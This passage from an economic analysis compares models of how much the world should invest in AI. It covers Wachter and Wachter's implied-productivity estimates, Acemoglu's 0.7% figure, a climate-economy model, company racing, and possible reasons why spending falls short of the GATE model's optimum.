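| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Total gain in GDP | AI's share of GDP | Yearly investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
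| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3.2 trillion |

Only the first line comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the 58% illustrates what two more breakthroughs would mean but isn't evidence that companies expect them.

The first line also points to a risk for the industry, which is that capex could fall sharply even if the companies are right about the jump they are now investing for. Once the buildout was finished, they would need only $441 billion a year to maintain the equipment, little more than half of what they are spending in 2026.

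The chance of another breakthrough can raise investment before anyone knows whether it will happen. In the simplest version of the model, which has no construction delays, a 50% chance of a breakthrough in 2029 makes it worth investing $1.7 trillion in 2028, or 5% of today's US GDP. If the breakthrough doesn't come, the companies will have built far more than they need, even though the investment was sensible at the time.

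Wachter and Wachter accept that managers may be wrong. They also find that if each company expects to be the only survivor and uses all its equipment for its own AI, the implied productivity jump ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. The problem remains, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers will want more equipment even if productivity doesn't change. If one of five equal competitors expected to win the whole market, it would want five times its present equipment.

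### What a small gain would justify

The same condition gives a rough rule for any estimate of AI's benefits. Each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year, and replacing what wears out costs 25 cents, so

$$\frac{\text{steady investment}}{\text{earnings of the equipment}} = \frac{\delta}{r+\delta} = \frac{0.25}{0.40} \approx 0.63$$

To keep investing $1 trillion a year worldwide, the owners of AI equipment would have to earn $1.6 trillion a year (1.3% of world GDP) from it after paying for electricity and staff. Investing 24% of world output, as in GATE, would require them to earn 38% of world output. That is close to the 40% that the world's workers now receive, so GATE's level of investment makes sense only if AI replaces nearly all of their work or makes the economy much larger.

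Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects far less. His 2024 estimate, which Wachter and Wachter cite, is that AI will raise productivity by a total of about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the saving on that work. If AI makes 5% of the economy's work 14% cheaper, for example, the whole economy gains 0.7%. The overall gain can therefore be small even when studies find that AI saves 20–50% of the time on particular tasks.

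A 0.7% gain in world output would be about $870 billion a year. Even if all of it went to the owners of AI equipment, it would support investment of about $540 billion a year, roughly half of the current amount. Either Acemoglu's estimate is too low or the companies are investing too much.

Martens's *The tension between AI and productivity* contrasts Acemoglu's estimate with Goldman Sachs's estimate of nearly 10%, which by the same rule would justify investing 6% of world GDP. Martens attributes the difference to Acemoglu's cautious assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect, how much it will save, and how many new tasks and how much new capital will follow. The method also barely accounts for work that no human can do. Acemoglu's number is therefore a good estimate of what the AI tools of 2023 would be worth if companies used them for a small part of their work, but it is a poor guide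 to the value of tools that can take on whole jobs.

Martens also extrapolates from past growth in training costs to project AI investment of $2.5 trillion in 2030, and describes this as 7% of world GDP. It is actually 7% of all world investment, and 1.7% of the $143 trillion that Martens uses for world GDP.

### Optimal investment in a climate model

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate, and calculates the best share of world output to invest in AI under two assumptions. In the first, AI helps growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and output per person grows by 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. In the second, AI resembles a new industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100.

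| Optimal AI investment in 2100, share of output | Little climate policy | Warming held below 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| AI like earlier information technology | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| AI like an industrial revolution | 5.1% | 12.7% |

Warming makes the world poorer, which lowers the return on AI equipment, so limiting it through climate policy raises the best level of investment. This effect is large in the second case because faster growth adds about 0.8°C of warming by 2100 if governments do little to limit it.

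In the modest case with little climate policy, the best share in 2050 is just under 2%, more than twice the current share. The world could have good reason to invest more in AI, then, even if AI never does anything more dramatic than computers and the internet did. But the world would have decades to build up to that level, and DICE-AI does not model in detail how AI improves, so it is little help in deciding how much to spend in 2027.

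Even the industrial revolution case justifies investing a smaller share of output in 2100 than GATE justifies immediately. Growth of 4.1% a year would be extraordinary for rich countries, but growth in GATE reaches several times that rate within a few years. In both models, a larger economic gain from AI justifies more investment, but the gain in GATE is larger and comes sooner.

### When companies race

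GATE's planner never builds two data centres to win the same customer. Competing companies do. In the simplest textbook contest, each company's chance of winning a fixed prize equals its share of total spending. With $n$ equal companies and a prize worth $V$, total spending settles at

$$\text{total spending} = V \times \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Two companies competing for a $1 trillion prize spend $500 billion between them, and five spend $800 billion. Each company's decision is rational, because spending less would make it less likely to win. But if their spending doesn't make the prize larger, most of the money is wasted from society's point of view.

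Real data centres are useful even when their owner loses the race, so the waste should be smaller. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models the contest in more detail, using data from company accounts and announced deals. In its main case, companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. If demand responds less to lower prices, so that extra capacity mostly pushes prices down, they invest about three times the best level. If those ratios held for the whole $1 trillion of worldwide spending, the best level would be about $670 billion in the main case and $330 billion in the second.

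Racing also makes a bust more likely in this model. Companies borrow to get ahead, and because AI hardware has few other uses, a company that fails has to sell its hardware cheaply. The BIS adds that shortages can encourage overinvestment, since companies sign long contracts to secure chips and power before they know how much they will need.

Companies may keep racing even if winning would be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, where too little safety can end in catastrophe. When the market is large enough, the firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Heavy investment would then not be evidence that the technology is worth having, but Wachter and Wachter's method has to assume that it is.

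GATE suggests that the world invests too little in AI, while Rungcharoenkitkul's model suggests that it invests too much. Both could be partly right. Customers may keep most of the benefit, which discourages investment, while AI companies duplicate one another's work competing for the rest.

### Why is actual spending so far below GATE's optimum?

Potlogea and Ho find it hard to say which explanation matters most. Besides uncertainty and benefits that go to others, they mention fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and a human tendency to expect that things will continue as normal. The main explanations predict different things:

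| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Investors doubt that AI will automate most work | Spending jumps whenever AI proves able to do a new kind of work |
| Customers keep most of the benefit | AI use soars while its price and the sellers' profits fall |
| Lenders won't provide enough money | AI companies pay much more to borrow than equally risky firms |
| Suppliers can't expand fast enough | Prices and waiting times rise, and suppliers build as quickly as they can |
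| GATE is wrong | Growth stays ordinary even after AI can do a large share of tasks |

Difficulty borrowing explains little of the gap so far, since the private lenders that Aldasoro and colleagues studied charged AI companies no more than a normal rate. Lenders would certainly refuse to provide $25 trillion, but because they doubted they would get it back.

Slow supply is a better explanation for any single year. Actual spending has already pushed up the prices of memory and chip rentals, and nobody could have bought $25 trillion of AI equipment in 2025 at close to normal prices. GATE includes adjustment costs to account for such shortages, but the optimal investment it calculates is still so high that those costs are probably set too low.

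Supply can't be the whole explanation, though, because chipmakers decide how much to expand. If they were confident that AI would soon do most of the world's work, they would be building factories on a matching scale, and GATE counts those factories as AI investment. Their orders for new factories and manufacturing tools would help show whether doubt or slow supply is limiting investment. If chip prices stay high and chipmakers still expand cautiously, they don't believe that demand will last.

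The profits of AI companies are the best test of whether investors can capture the benefit. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* argues for judging this by lasting cash flow after depreciation, energy costs and competition, measured separately for each part of the industry. Chipmakers can earn a great deal while their customers lose money. On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, the hyperscalers' equipment will be worth about $1.7 trillion after 2027 and will have to earn about $670 billion a year, of which $250 billion is profit after depreciation. If customers save far more than that by using AI but the companies earn far less, the investment will have been bad for shareholders even though it benefited the world.

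GATE itself will take longer to test. Its growth forecasts assumed investment that never happened, so ordinary growth in 2027 won't refute them. A fairer test will come when AI can do about 30% of tasks, the point at which growth exceeds 20% a year under GATE's default settings. That 30% includes tasks AI is able to do but companies haven't yet given it, so slow adoption alone could make growth far lower. If growth stayed low after companies had adopted AI widely, the remaining human work would be limiting output much more than Epoch AI assumed, and the case for investing a tenth or a quarter of world output would largely disappear.
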